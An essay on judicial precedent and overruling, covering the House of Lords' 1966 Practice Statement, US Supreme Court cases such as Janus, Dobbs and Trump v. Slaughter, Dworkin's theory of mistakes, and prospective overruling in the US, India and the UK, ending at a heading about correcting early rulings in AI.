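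Judges found ways around the rule. In 1929 the Lords held that a colliery owed no duty of care to a trespassing child killed by its haulage machinery. A year later they awarded damages to two children injured by another company's haulage machinery, reasoning that the workmen knew children were likely to be on it when they started it. Reed (2023), in *Departing from Precedent*, a lecture he gave as President of the UK Supreme Court, repeats the phrase "judicial gymnastics" for such efforts. He also reports the objection that distinguishing cases on poor grounds damages the certainty the strict rule was meant to protect. In 1931, a lawyer advising the parents of another injured child would have had two rulings on similar facts and little idea which one a court would apply.

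On 26 July 1966, before the day's judgments, the Lord Chancellor read out the Practice Statement on behalf of the Lords. Gardiner (1966) called precedent "an indispensable foundation" for deciding what the law is, but said that following it too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. The Lords would treat their past rulings as normally binding but depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The statement did not change the duties of any other court.

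The Lords did not try to overrule *London Tramways*, and they could not have done so if it had truly bound them. They treated the rule as a practice they had adopted and could give up. A rule about precedent cannot easily get its authority from a precedent, because a court that doubts the rule will also doubt whether an earlier case can settle the matter.

The Lords apparently first used the new power in 1972, according to *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court* (Burrows 2024), a lecture by a serving justice. A six-year-old boy had wandered onto an electrified railway line beside a field where children played, through a fence that had been broken for months. The Lords overruled the colliery case and held that the railway owed him a limited duty of care. Burrows counts 14 cases in which the Lords overruled themselves and expressly cited the Statement before the Supreme Court replaced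 them in 2009, about one every three years. He counts only three in the Supreme Court. Alan Paterson, a scholar of the Lords, put the Lords' total at almost 25.

Counting is difficult partly because the judges have sometimes overruled a case without mentioning the Statement, as in *Jogee* in 2016. Burrows thinks they should stop doing this. In 2018 the Supreme Court overruled a 2007 ruling on the interest the tax authority owed on money it had wrongly collected, which saved the authority £4–5 billion. Nobody had asked the court to overrule it. A party who wants the court to overrule a case has to say so when seeking permission to appeal, and the court then convenes at least seven of its twelve justices instead of the usual five. Only five sat in the 2018 case. Burrows, who had been one of the authority's barristers, considers the 2007 ruling a plausible view of the law and doubts that it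 should have been overruled.

A court can also keep a holding while rejecting the reasons behind it. In the 1970s the Lords held that local building inspectors owed a duty of care to tenants whose flats had cracked, using a general two-stage test for negligence. They rejected the test in a later case about company auditors, but Burrows points out that inspectors still owed the duty until the Lords overruled the holding in 1990. This removes a bad argument without harming people who relied on the result, but it may leave a holding in force with no reasons to support it.

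### What counts as a reason to overrule

British judges agree that they need more reason to overrule a case than thinking they would have decided it differently. Reed gives examples of what is enough. In 1985 the Lords largely let doctors decide how much to tell patients about the risks of treatment. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in 2015, in the case of a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not warned her that her baby might be too large for a safe normal delivery, because patients had come to expect a part in decisions about their treatment. In 2013 the court dropped a ruling only three years old about the human rights of soldiers abroad, after the European Court of Human Rights had taken a different view.

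Burrows says a court should ask only how clear it is, with hindsight, that the old ruling was wrong in law, and how much disruption overruling it would cause. Reed adds that recent rulings tend to be easier to reconsider, because fewer people have relied on them. Burrows replies that age matters only as a sign of disruption. He cites a 2023 case in which the justices refused to overrule a decision partly because they had made it so recently and had since endorsed it.

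American justices have written longer lists of factors to weigh before overruling. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the US Supreme Court overruled a 1977 decision that had let public employers charge non-union workers for the cost of bargaining on their behalf. The majority weighed the quality of the old reasoning, the workability of the rule, its consistency with related rulings, later developments, and reliance. Workability means whether courts can apply a rule consistently. The 1977 rule allowed fees for bargaining but not for politics, and the majority thought that judges could not reliably separate the two. *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which required unanimous juries in state trials for serious crimes, used much the same list but left out workability. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, added the nature of the error and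 the ruling's effect on other areas of law.

Most of these factors bear on one of Burrows's two questions. Poor reasoning and conflict with other rulings are evidence that the first court was wrong. The more people have relied on a ruling, the more disruptive it is to overrule it. Workability and later developments concern what people have learned since the ruling, which is often the best reason to think a later court knows more than the first.

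| Case | Ruling overruled | Age | Vote to overrule | The majority's answer to reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Janus* | *Abood* (1977) | 41 years | 5 to 4 | Union contracts were short, and the Court had been signalling its doubts for years |
| *Ramos* | *Apodaca* (1972) | 48 years | 6 to 3 | Only two states would have to hold new trials, and defendants' liberty mattered more |
| *Dobbs* | *Roe* (1973) and *Casey* (1992) | 49 years for *Roe* | 5 to 4 | Nobody had relied on the right in the way that people rely on property and contract rules |
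| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | 91 years | 6 to 3 | Congress may not rely on power that the Constitution gives to the President |

Reliance did not save the ruling in any of the four cases, but the table contains only cases in which the Court overruled. In *Kimble*, the possibility that businesses had written contracts around the patent rule helped save it. The Court has also been inconsistent about what it counts as reliance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* separates economic reliance from reliance by society and by government. The *Dobbs* majority gave little weight to the claim that people had organised their lives around access to abortion, the kind of reliance the dissenters considered most important.

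A court can emphasise reliance on a ruling when it wants to keep it, or the ruling's poor reasoning when it wants to overrule it. The Congressional Research Service concludes that it is difficult to predict when the Court will overrule, partly because the justices have never given a complete list of factors or said how they weigh them.

### Statutes and the Constitution

In *Kimble*, Kagan noted that the Court is slower to overrule its readings of statutes than its readings of the Constitution, because critics of a statutory ruling can take their complaints to Congress. Justice Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*, that it is usually more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right". But he thought the Court had to correct its own constitutional mistakes, because legislators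 can hardly ever do so.

Burrows rejects the British version of this distinction. He argues that Parliament has little time for technical reforms, so a misreading of a statute left for Parliament to fix usually stays unfixed. If judges adopt the reading they now think correct, Parliament can still reverse them. He and Kagan differ mainly over what a legislature's silence means. If silence usually shows that legislators are content, courts should leave the ruling alone, but if it shows only that they are busy or divided, courts can infer very little from it. Douglas's point in *Flood*, that Congress's inaction on baseball proved nothing either way, supports Burrows.

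### How often the US Supreme Court overrules

Counts of the cases the US Supreme Court has overruled differ. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Roberts court stare decisis penchant to be tested shortly* (2019) gives 236 up to 2016, from a Government Publishing Office list, and cites a separate official count of 138 overrulings that concerned the Constitution. The National Constitution Center cites the Library of Congress for an estimated 232 between 1810 and 2020, a smaller total even though the Court overruled several more cases after 2016. One reason lists differ is that readers sometimes have to deduce an overruling from the principles of related cases, and may disagree, as the Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) notes.

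Both totals average slightly more than one overruling a year. Neither includes *Dobbs*, *Slaughter* or the 2024 decision *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' forty-year practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.

### How Humphrey's Executor fell

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 to police unfair competition. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute lets the President dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1926, the Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States*, a case about a postmaster, that the President may dismiss executive officers at will. When President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, without citing any of the causes in the statute, the Court had to decide whether the *Myers* rule covered him.

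In 1935 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the president's unrestricted power to remove postmasters did not extend to members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court reasoned that a commissioner, unlike a postmaster, exercised "no part of the executive power". The commission's work was "quasi-legislative" when it investigated and reported for Congress, and "quasi-judicial" when it advised courts on remedies. Congress could therefore protect its members from dismissal without cause.

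In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court describes how its decisions after 1935 weakened the reasoning of *Humphrey's* without overruling it. In 1976 the Court held that suing people to enforce the law is an executive task, and in 1983 it said the same of making rules under powers that Congress has delegated. In 1988 it admitted that even the powers the commission had in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend *Humphrey's* to agencies with a different structure.

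In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, saying that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. The trial judge ruled for her, holding that *Humphrey's* was binding, and the appeal court refused to suspend the judge's order because the Supreme Court had already settled the question. Both courts were following a 1989 Supreme Court rule that lower courts must apply a precedent that directly controls their case, even if later rulings have undermined the reasons for it, and leave any overruling to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court then suspended the order, took the case before the appeal court had decided it, and ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

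Chief Justice Roberts first argued that almost nothing remained of *Humphrey's* except the point that an agency with no executive power need not answer to the President, then wrote that the Court overruled whatever else was left. He called the decision "a result in search of a rationale" and found that every factor counted against keeping it. Its reasoning depended on the word "quasi", and it conflicted with nearly every later case on the subject. Judges did not know how to apply it, and disagreed about whether it protected all multi-member agencies, only politically balanced ones, or only those that resembled the commission of 1935. Congress had relied on it, but Roberts denied that this reliance was legitimate. No branch of government, he wrote, can gain power through "adverse possession", the doctrine by which someone who occupies another person's land long enough comes to own it.

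Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Jackson, thought that stare decisis should have made the case "profoundly easy", because *Humphrey's* had upheld the same provision for the same agency against the same challenge. She read the history differently. In 1958 a unanimous Court had relied on *Humphrey's* to protect members of a commission on war claims. The 1988 decision protected an independent prosecutor and so, in her view, expanded *Humphrey's*. Roberts's lead opinion in 2020 had suggested that Congress could cure the defect in a consumer-finance agency by replacing its single head with several members. Meanwhile, Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built other agencies on the model of the one in *Humphrey's*.

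Roberts replied that the dissenters were defending a version of *Humphrey's* that did not exist, since they never claimed that today's commission exercises no executive power. He also accused them of casting *Myers* aside. Each side defended one old precedent and criticized another, so the Court could not use stare decisis to choose between them.

Two of Roberts's factors need some caution. *Humphrey's* conflicted with later cases partly because the Court had narrowed it in those cases, and it was hard to apply partly because the Court had removed its reasoning and left its result. Justices who want to overrule a precedent can create both conditions over a few decades. In the majority's defence, deliberate erosion is an unlikely explanation for the early stages, because the decisions of 1976, 1983 and 1988 came from differently composed courts, and the 1988 admission came in a decision that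 upheld a limit on dismissal.

In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about what had been built on the old ruling. After 1935, Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps only because it thought the President could not control those agencies. By overruling *Humphrey's*, the Court removed the agencies' protection from the President but left their powers in place, so the President now controls those powers. Congress can grant such powers by a simple majority, but a President would probably veto an attempt to take them back, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. Gorsuch wanted the Court to limit the delegated powers itself. His argument applies to any ruling on which others have built, because correcting that ruling alone may produce an arrangement nobody would have chosen at the start.

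### For and against keeping a ruling thought wrong

The strongest reason to keep a bad ruling is that people have planned around it. A carrier that built no depots because the clock ruling put losses on buyers cannot cheaply reverse that decision, and if courts overruled freely, carriers would have to insure against changes in the law as well as theft. This argument is weaker when nobody plans around a rule, as with *Anderton v Ryan*. It also does not account for the harm to people who never had a chance to plan around the rule, such as the defendants whom Louisiana juries convicted by ten votes to two.

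Equal treatment also seems to favour keeping a ruling, but it has more force when the old and new rules are both acceptable than when the old one is unjust. If a court overrules the clock ruling in 1990, a buyer who lost a parcel in 1988 and went to court promptly bears the loss, while a buyer with the same complaint two years later does not. Keeping the ruling would treat them equally only by making the second buyer lose as well. If both rules are acceptable, neither buyer suffers an injustice, and the only complaint is that they were treated differently. If the old rule is unjust, fairness does not require courts to repeat it, just as it did not require giving the next carrier the same luck.

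Precedent also restrains judges. Sotomayor wrote in a U.S. Supreme Court dissent that the Constitution's wisdom "does not belong to today's Justices alone". A justice who has to follow rulings she dislikes has less opportunity to turn her own politics into law. But precedent also gives lasting power to whichever justices ruled first, and they were not elected either. Precedent may not restrain judges very well. Before 1966 the House of Lords could not overrule its own decisions, but it could distinguish them, and a judge who distinguishes on a thin ground changes the law without having to admit or defend the change. A judge who openly overrules has to say why the old ruling was wrong, and critics can then answer her.

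In a 1972 case about a five-year-old ruling, Lord Pearson considered legal questions with two tenable answers. If a second bench may overrule the first because it prefers the other answer, he argued, a third bench may restore the original, and no decision is ever final. The same thing happens in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model of overruling when the judges at the two extremes take turns. Pearson's argument is a good reason to leave tenable rulings alone, but it does not protect a ruling that no informed judge would now defend. That explains why Burrows asks whether a ruling was clearly wrong, and not merely whether the present court would have decided otherwise.

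### An old mistake or a new majority

A court that overrules always says that the earlier court was mistaken. Critics often say that only the court's membership has changed, as the dissenters did in *Janus* and *Dobbs*. Reed describes a milder form of this problem in Britain, where five of twelve justices hear most cases and a different five might have decided differently. The enlarged panel is meant to reduce that risk, but it does little about a change in the whole court's membership.

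A narrow vote to overrule can be poor evidence that the earlier ruling was a mistake. Suppose, as in the cascade example, that each judge is right 60% of the time, but that all of them now vote on their own views. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 1.5. If five judges make a ruling unanimously, and years later a bench of seven votes four to three to overrule it, eight of the twelve judges have supported the old ruling. The odds are about 5 to 1 that it was right. If all seven had voted to overrule, the odds would be 2.25 to 1 that they were right, a probability of 69%.

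The result changes if experience of the rule has raised each later judge's accuracy to 70%. A unanimous bench of seven is then right about 98% of the time when it overrules the earlier five, but a bench that splits four to three is still probably wrong. This arithmetic supports Burrows, who agrees that the Supreme Court should tend not to overrule its own decisions unless all the justices hearing the case think it should.

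Across *Humphrey's* and *Slaughter*, the justices voted twelve to six for the commissioner's protection. But adding the votes assumes that all the justices were answering the same question, and they may not have been, because the commission had narrower powers in 1935 than when Slaughter was dismissed. It also assumes that the justices voted independently, though judges on the same court argue with each other, read the same briefs and often share an outlook.

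The reasons the votes changed are better evidence. A court has good grounds for calling a ruling a mistake if it can point to something the first court did not know, such as the older cases on accomplices that nobody cited in 1984. Its grounds are stronger if some of the judges who made the ruling have changed their minds, because new appointments cannot explain those votes. Three justices changed their minds before *Barnette*, and Lord Bridge did in 1986.

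Agreement between judges who usually disagree is also reassuring. Liberal justices joined Gorsuch's opinion for the Court in *Ramos*, and Kagan dissented alongside two conservatives. In *Slaughter*, the justices divided exactly by the party of the President who had appointed them, which suggests that outlook played a large part. The division does not show which side was right, since a court may have to wait for new members before it can correct an error, as it partly did in *Barnette*.

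### Dworkin's theory of mistakes

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a way to treat a ruling as a mistake without overruling it. He distinguished a decision's enactment force, which is its effect on the disputes its own terms cover, from its gravitational force, which is its pull on similar disputes outside those terms. Dworkin thought gravitational force came from fairness, because a government that recognises a principle in one person's case should recognise it for others in a similar position. If the first decision was a mistake, fairness gives no reason to extend it to other disputes.

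Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who looks for the principles that best justify all past law. No coherent set of principles will justify everything, so Hercules has to set some decisions aside. Dworkin required him to have a theory of mistakes, one part of which says what follows from calling a decision a mistake. The decision always loses its gravitational force, which is its influence on cases its terms don't cover. Dworkin called the mistake embedded if the decision still governs the cases its terms do cover, and corrigible if it doesn't. A mistaken statute is the clearest example of an embedded mistake, because judges cannot repeal it. Hercules must apply a law that limits an airline's liability for accidents even if no good principle supports it, but he need not treat it as a reason to limit anyone else's liability.

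The other part limits how many decisions Hercules can set aside and of what kind. He cannot call every decision that conflicts with his theory a mistake, because a theory that rejects most past decisions does not justify them. Dworkin said Hercules can show that a decision is a mistake by showing that its principle has lost so much support among lawyers and officials that it is unlikely to produce further decisions, or that the principle is unjust.

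Under the theory, a trial judge applying the clock ruling in 1970 should keep making buyers bear the loss of parcels stolen from their doorsteps. She should not extend the ruling to parcels stolen from a shared hallway or a locker unless some better principle supports the same result. The Supreme Court handled the baseball exemption in much this way when it left the clubs their immunity but refused to extend it to boxing or football. It did something similar with *Humphrey's* in 2010 and 2020.

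Treating a ruling as an embedded mistake protects people who have relied on it and stops it from spreading, but it means deliberately treating like cases differently. Curt Flood was in the same position as a football player in every way that mattered, and he lost because the Court had ruled on baseball first. The approach also leaves in place the rulings that judges have already derived from the mistake. By the time Lord Mustill expressed his unease about joint enterprise in 1997, the doctrine had been spreading for thirteen years.

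Dworkin's theory also doesn't settle which decisions are mistakes, because two judges can each find principles that justify most of the record but leave out different parts of it. In *Slaughter*, Roberts set aside *Humphrey's* and relied on *Myers* and the practice of the first Congress and early presidents. Sotomayor gave more weight to the agencies that Congress and presidents had created together over the past 140 years. The justices disagreed on the question Dworkin would have asked, which is who had the better justification for the record as a whole.

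## Should an overruling apply to the past or only to the future?

When a common-law court overrules a precedent, it normally applies the new rule to every dispute that is still open, including disputes about events that took place while the old rule stood. For example, Harry Tompkins, who was hit by a passing train in Pennsylvania, won $30,000 under *Swift v. Tyson*. The Supreme Court then overruled *Swift* in his own case, and he ended up with nothing.

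The traditional explanation is that judges declare the law and do not make it. On that view, the old decision was a mistaken statement of the law, so correcting it does not change the law. *The Effect of an Overruling Decision* (1940) quotes the legal philosopher John Austin, who called this a "childish fiction".

*Prospective Overruling Unravelled* (Beswick, 2021) defends retroactivity while accepting that judges make law. It argues that they make law only by deciding disputes, and disputes are about things that have already happened. The manufacturer in the ginger beer case had bottled the drink before any court announced the rule that made him liable. If the judges had announced the rule but excused him, they would have decided his case by the old rule, which they thought was wrong.

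Retroactivity is also limited because courts do not reopen finished lawsuits and people lose the right to sue after a fixed time. If buyers have six years to sue, a court that overrules the clock ruling in 1990 exposes carriers to claims from only the last six of the sixty years the ruling stood.

### Where a court can draw the line

Prospective overruling limits the new rule to future conduct or cases, wholly or in part. Suppose the highest court overrules the clock ruling in June 1990, in a case brought by Dunn, whose parcel disappeared in 1988. Ellis and Ford each lost a parcel in 1989. Ellis has already sued, but Ford has not. Thieves take Gray's parcel in 1991 and Hill's in 1993.

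| Disputes the new rule governs | Dunn | Ellis | Ford | Gray | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All open disputes (full retroactivity) | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| Dunn's case and later thefts | wins | loses | loses | wins | wins |
| Dunn's case, lawsuits under way and later thefts | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins |
| Later thefts only ("pure" prospective overruling) | loses | loses | loses | wins | wins |
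| Thefts from 1 January 1992 | loses | loses | loses | loses | wins |

A delayed start gives people time to adapt, and carriers might need that time to build depots. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed a similar delay in 1985, after holding that Manitoba's laws were invalid because the province had enacted them only in English. Applying that ruling at once would have left Manitoba with almost no law, so the judges kept the statutes in force while the province translated them.

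### The American experiment

The leading American case on prospective overruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Great Northern Railway Co. v. Sunburst Oil & Refining Co* (1932). In 1921, Montana's highest court ruled that shippers could recover past freight charges that the state's railroad board later found excessive. Sunburst shipped fuel between 1926 and 1928 at a rate that overstated the fuel's weight per gallon. The board found the rate excessive, and Sunburst sued for the difference. Montana's court then decided that its 1921 ruling was wrong and that it would not follow it in future cases. It still applied the ruling to Sunburst's shipments because people had relied on it, so the railway had to pay.

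The railway argued that this violated the federal Constitution. Justice Cardozo replied that the Constitution "has no voice upon the subject", so each state could choose whether its overrulings applied to the past or only to the future. He described the new rule as a prophecy about how courts would decide future cases, and said it might not come true. Since the court had announced the rule without using it to decide the case, a later court could arguably treat it as a non-binding remark.

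The Supreme Court began limiting how far its criminal rulings applied to past cases in *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965). Four years earlier, it had barred state courts from using evidence that the police had seized illegally. Victor Linkletter's burglary conviction was already final by then, meaning his ordinary appeals had ended. The Court refused to apply the new rule to him, reasoning that the rule was meant to deter illegal searches and that releasing him could not deter a search that had already happened.

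That reasoning let the Court choose a different cut-off for each new rule. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), it required the police to warn suspects of their rights and applied the rule to the defendants in the four cases it had heard. A week later, it ruled that other defendants would benefit only if their trials began after the *Miranda* decision. Justice Harlan came to object that a court should not apply a new rule to one appeal and refuse it to identical ones.

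The Court adopted his view in *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), which applied new rules for criminal trials to every case not yet final. Under *Teague v. Lane* (1989), new rules of procedure would not normally help prisoners who asked a federal court to review convictions that were already final, a process called collateral review. One exception covered "watershed" rules essential to a fair trial, and the usual example was the 1963 ruling that gave poor defendants a right to a lawyer.

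Civil cases followed the same pattern. In *Chevron Oil v. Huson* (1971), the Court let judges limit a ruling to the future after asking whether the ruling broke with clear precedent, whether applying it to past events would serve its purpose, and how much hardship that would cause. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), about refunds for retired federal employees whom Virginia had taxed unlawfully, the Court took away most of that discretion. Once the Court applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply the rule to every case still open, even if the events happened before the ruling. State courts may still limit their rulings on state law to the future, as Montana's did.

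### Ramos and Edwards

A Louisiana jury convicted Thedrick Edwards in 2007 by a non-unanimous vote. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Limits Relief for People Who Were Wrongly Convicted*, he was sentenced to life without parole. His appeals had ended before *Ramos*, the 2020 ruling on unanimous juries. Evangelisto Ramos, convicted by ten of twelve Louisiana jurors, was still appealing, so he received a new trial. A jury acquitted him in 2023.

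Edwards argued that unanimity was a watershed rule, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021). Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the rule was procedural, and that it was new because *Ramos* had repudiated the 1972 decision that allowed split verdicts. He compared it with important rules that the Court had refused to apply to old convictions, including the right to a jury trial itself. No rule had met the watershed exception since 1989, and Kavanaugh concluded that the exception "retains no vitality", as the ABA Journal's *Requirement for jury unanimity in serious cases isn't retroactive, Supreme Court rules* reports.

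Justice Kagan had dissented in *Ramos* because she thought the Court should keep the 1972 precedent. In *Edwards* she argued that if unanimity was as basic as the *Ramos* majority claimed, it had to be a watershed rule. She also objected that nobody had asked the Court to abolish the watershed exception. Law360's *Justices Limit New Trials For Non-Unanimous Convictions* quotes her complaint that the majority gave "only the sketchiest of reasons" for doing so. In her view, the Court discarded the exception, which was part of another precedent, to limit the effect of overruling the 1972 decision.

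The Brennan Center, a legal institute that criticised the decision, said it left thousands of prisoners without relief. Wash Park Prophet (2021), a blog, gave a range from hundreds to several thousand. State courts could still apply *Ramos* to old convictions under their own law, and in 2022 Oregon's highest court did so while Louisiana's refused.

States have a real interest in keeping convictions final, because witnesses die and evidence disappears. But who benefits from an overruling depends partly on how fast the courts work. If two men received the same split verdict on the same day in 2016, the one whose appeal was still pending in 2020 would get a new trial, and the one whose appeal had ended would stay in prison. English prisoners convicted before *Jogee* faced a similar barrier.

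### India and the United Kingdom

India adopted prospective overruling in *Golak Nath v. State of Punjab* (1967). Two earlier decisions had let Parliament amend the Constitution in ways that restricted fundamental rights, and the states had relied on them to redistribute farmland. In *Golak Nath*, a majority of eleven judges held that Parliament had no such power. Chief Justice Subba Rao feared "chaos" if the land reforms fell, so the Court kept the existing amendments valid and barred Parliament only from making new ones that restricted fundamental rights. The landowners therefore lost, although the majority had accepted their argument. Subba Rao allowed only the Supreme Court to use the new technique, and only in constitutional matters, but later judges used it in other matters too. In 2012 the Court applied its new reading of the arbitration statute only to agreements made after its judgment.

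The Supreme Court of India's *Mineral Area Development Authority v. Steel Authority of India* (2024) shows when the Court will refuse to limit an overruling to the future. In 1989 the Court had blocked states from imposing certain taxes on minerals. A smaller bench cast doubt on that ruling in 2004, and nine judges overruled it in July 2024. Mining companies, which had priced their bids on the old law, asked the Court to apply the new ruling only to the future. The judges refused because that limit normally protects laws that a new ruling would strike down, and this ruling upheld the states' laws. Applying it only to the future would have meant testing those laws against a precedent the Court had just rejected.

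The Court still eased the burden on the companies. States could not demand the tax on transactions before 1 April 2005, companies could pay in instalments over twelve years from April 2026, and the states had to waive interest and penalties for the period before the ruling. Steel Authority of India alone had estimated the revived demands at about 30 billion rupees. These terms gave the companies much of the protection they wanted, without the Court holding that the law had been different before 2024.

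British judges have been more cautious. In a case about compulsory purchase, Lord Reid stated the traditional position that the Lords could not hold that "the law was one thing yesterday but is to be something different tomorrow". The House of Lords faced the question directly in *National Westminster Bank Plc v Spectrum Plus Ltd and Others* (2005). A company had borrowed from a bank and pledged the money its customers owed it. When the company failed, the bank claimed that money ahead of the tax authorities. A 1979 High Court ruling supported the bank, and lenders had used the same standard form ever since. The bank asked that any overruling of the 1979 decision apply only to the future. The tax authorities were content to assume that the Lords had this power, so the judges arranged for a barrister to argue that the Lords lacked it.

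Seven judges overruled the 1979 *Siebe Gorman* decision and applied the new rule to the bank. Lord Nicholls would not rule out prospective overruling in an exceptional case, remarking that "Never say never" is a wise judicial precept (*Former HL decision in Siebe Gorman overruled*). But according to A&L Goodbody's *Banking Case Law* (2005), the Lords thought that limiting this ruling to the future would have denied the tax authorities and similar creditors money they had just shown they were entitled to. The article *Why Spectrum Plus is bad news* gave an estimate that the decision would change who got paid in more than 550 insolvencies.

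### Does sparing the past make courts readier to correct mistakes?

A court deciding whether to overrule weighs the mistake against the disruption of correcting it. Applying the new rule only to the future avoids much of that disruption, so a court that can do this is likely to overrule more often. Opponents of prospective overruling accept this prediction. Beswick quotes the Australian lawyer Keith Mason, who called the technique's capacity to encourage judicial activism its "major benefit or detriment", depending on one's point of view.

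*Ramos* is direct evidence that judges overrule more readily when past cases can be left alone. In a part of his opinion that three other justices joined, Gorsuch wrote that under *Teague* the Court could say what the Constitution requires and leave the states' interest in finished convictions for a later case. Kavanaugh, who also voted to overrule, expected old convictions to stand and treated this as a reason why the states' reliance was no obstacle. Neither said he would otherwise have voted differently. *Golak Nath* fits the same pattern, since it is hard to imagine the judges overruling if that had meant cancelling seventeen years of land reform.

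The baseball litigation is evidence to the contrary. When the Supreme Court kept the antitrust exemption in *Flood v. Kuhn* in June 1972, one of its stated worries was that overruling would apply to the past. Six months earlier, in *Chevron Oil*, it had set out a test for when a decision could apply only to the future. The justices could have freed future players without making the clubs liable for past conduct, but they left the matter to Congress. Either the worry about the past was not what held them back, or being able to limit a ruling to the future was not enough to persuade them to overrule.

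The number of overrulings is also a poor guide. The Court made some of its best-known criminal overrulings, including those on illegal searches and the right to a lawyer, before *Linkletter*. It seems to have adopted prospective overruling partly to contain changes it had already made. It kept overruling civil precedents, such as *Abood*, after *Harper* restricted the technique. In criminal cases, *Teague* still protects most old convictions, so there is no recent period in which overrulings applied fully to the past to compare with *Ramos*.

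Beswick notes that senior judges in the United Kingdom have never outright used prospective overruling, which changes the law only for the future, since one of them first raised it in 1972. He takes this as some evidence that having the option does not cause a surge in judicial lawmaking. The evidence is weak, because we can't observe the effects of prospective overruling where judges haven't used it. The British record does show that a top court can correct its own rulings and apply the correction to past events, as the House of Lords did repeatedly after 1966. A proper test would compare courts that use prospective overruling with similar courts that do not, and Beswick cites no such study.

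Even if prospective overruling leads to more overruling, Gennaioli and Shleifer's model of biased judges suggests that the law may not improve. A correction that is easy to make is also easy to reverse. The Indian Supreme Court overruled *Golak Nath* after six years.

### What the winner gets

Pure prospective overruling gives people less reason to challenge a bad rule. Suppose thieves take a £40,000 painting from a buyer's doorstep, and she has a 10% chance of persuading the court to overrule the clock ruling. Under full retroactivity, that chance is worth £4,000 to her. If the court would change the rule only for later thefts, the chance is worth nothing to her, since she does not expect to order another painting. The hotel chain would still have a reason to sue, because it expects many more thefts. Challenges would therefore come from parties with a continuing stake in the rule, and courts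 already hear from them disproportionately.

Defenders reply that courts would rarely use the technique, so a claimant could not know in advance that she would get nothing for winning. If the court applied the new rule only to the future in one overruling out of ten, the buyer's chance would still be worth £3,600. But a court is most likely to do this where many people have relied on the old rule. Someone challenging an entrenched ruling can therefore guess that she will get nothing even if she wins, and those are the rulings it is most important to challenge. One proposal is for the state to pay such claimants' legal costs, which would remove their loss but give them no gain.

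The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in an antitrust case brought by Richard Simpson, who lost his petrol station after selling below the price his supplier had set. In 1964 the Court held that the supplier's arrangement was illegal but left open whether some damages suits should be exempt from the new rule. The trial court relied on that reservation to deny Simpson any damages. In 1969 the Supreme Court reversed, explaining that it had never meant to deny the benefit of the ruling to the man who had won it.

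Applying the new rule to the winner as well as to future cases restores the incentive, but then Dunn recovers and Ellis does not, only because Dunn's case reached the highest court first. When Ireland's Supreme Court struck down certain tax provisions in 1980, it tried extending the benefit to people who had already sued. That rewards anyone who files a claim as a precaution whenever a rule looks vulnerable. If everyone did so, the ruling would be almost fully retroactive and would involve more paperwork.

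### Like cases, and judges as legislators

Pure prospective overruling treats Ford and Gray differently because one theft took place before June 1990 and the other after. The British lawyer Andrew Nicol argued in 1976 that such cases are not really alike, since people could justifiably rely on the old rule until the court rejected it. His argument is persuasive for a bank that drafted thousands of contracts around a precedent, but much less so for Ford, who had probably never heard of the clock ruling, and for a carrier that would have left her parcel on the step under either rule. Asking each party to prove reliance would be fairer but unworkable, because the law at a given moment would differ from person to person. If judges instead ask what a reasonable person would have relied on, they have to guess about many people who are not in court.

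Beswick's main answer to the reliance argument is that a precedent is usually in doubt before a court overrules it. Critics attack it and judges hint at its weakness, so careful people are warned. For example, English courts qualified and questioned barristers' immunity from negligence claims for decades before the House of Lords abolished it in 2000. But an overruling can come without warning, as in *Erie*, where neither side had asked the Court to overrule *Swift*.

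The objection that prospective overruling turns judges into legislators is partly about legitimacy. Australia's High Court rejected the practice in 1997, calling it a "perversion of judicial power" to keep enforcing what a court has acknowledged is not the law. The objection is also about information, because if the new rule will not decide Dunn's case, her lawyer has little reason to present evidence about its effects, and the carriers and buyers it will govern are mostly absent. This adds to Schauer's worry about rules drawn from a single dispute, since the court does not even have the discipline of applying the rule to that dispute.

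Beswick would leave it to legislatures, which can weigh the cost, to protect past dealings from an overruling. In 2014 a New Zealand tribunal found that the government had spent seventeen years underpaying welfare claimants by one day's benefit. Repaying them would have cost about NZ$6 million for each year, and Parliament passed a retroactive law that denied them any repayment. Beswick admits that many people found this unsavoury, but thinks it better for politicians to bear the criticism than for judges. His solution depends on legislators acting, and individual claimants often cannot get their attention the way a government facing an expensive ruling usually can.

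Overruling can also threaten earlier rulings that rest on the old one. When the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies in *Loper Bright*, it kept in force the specific holdings that courts had reached by deferring. The fact that a holding relied on deference is not enough reason to overturn it.

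## Are early rulings harder to correct in an AI than in a court?

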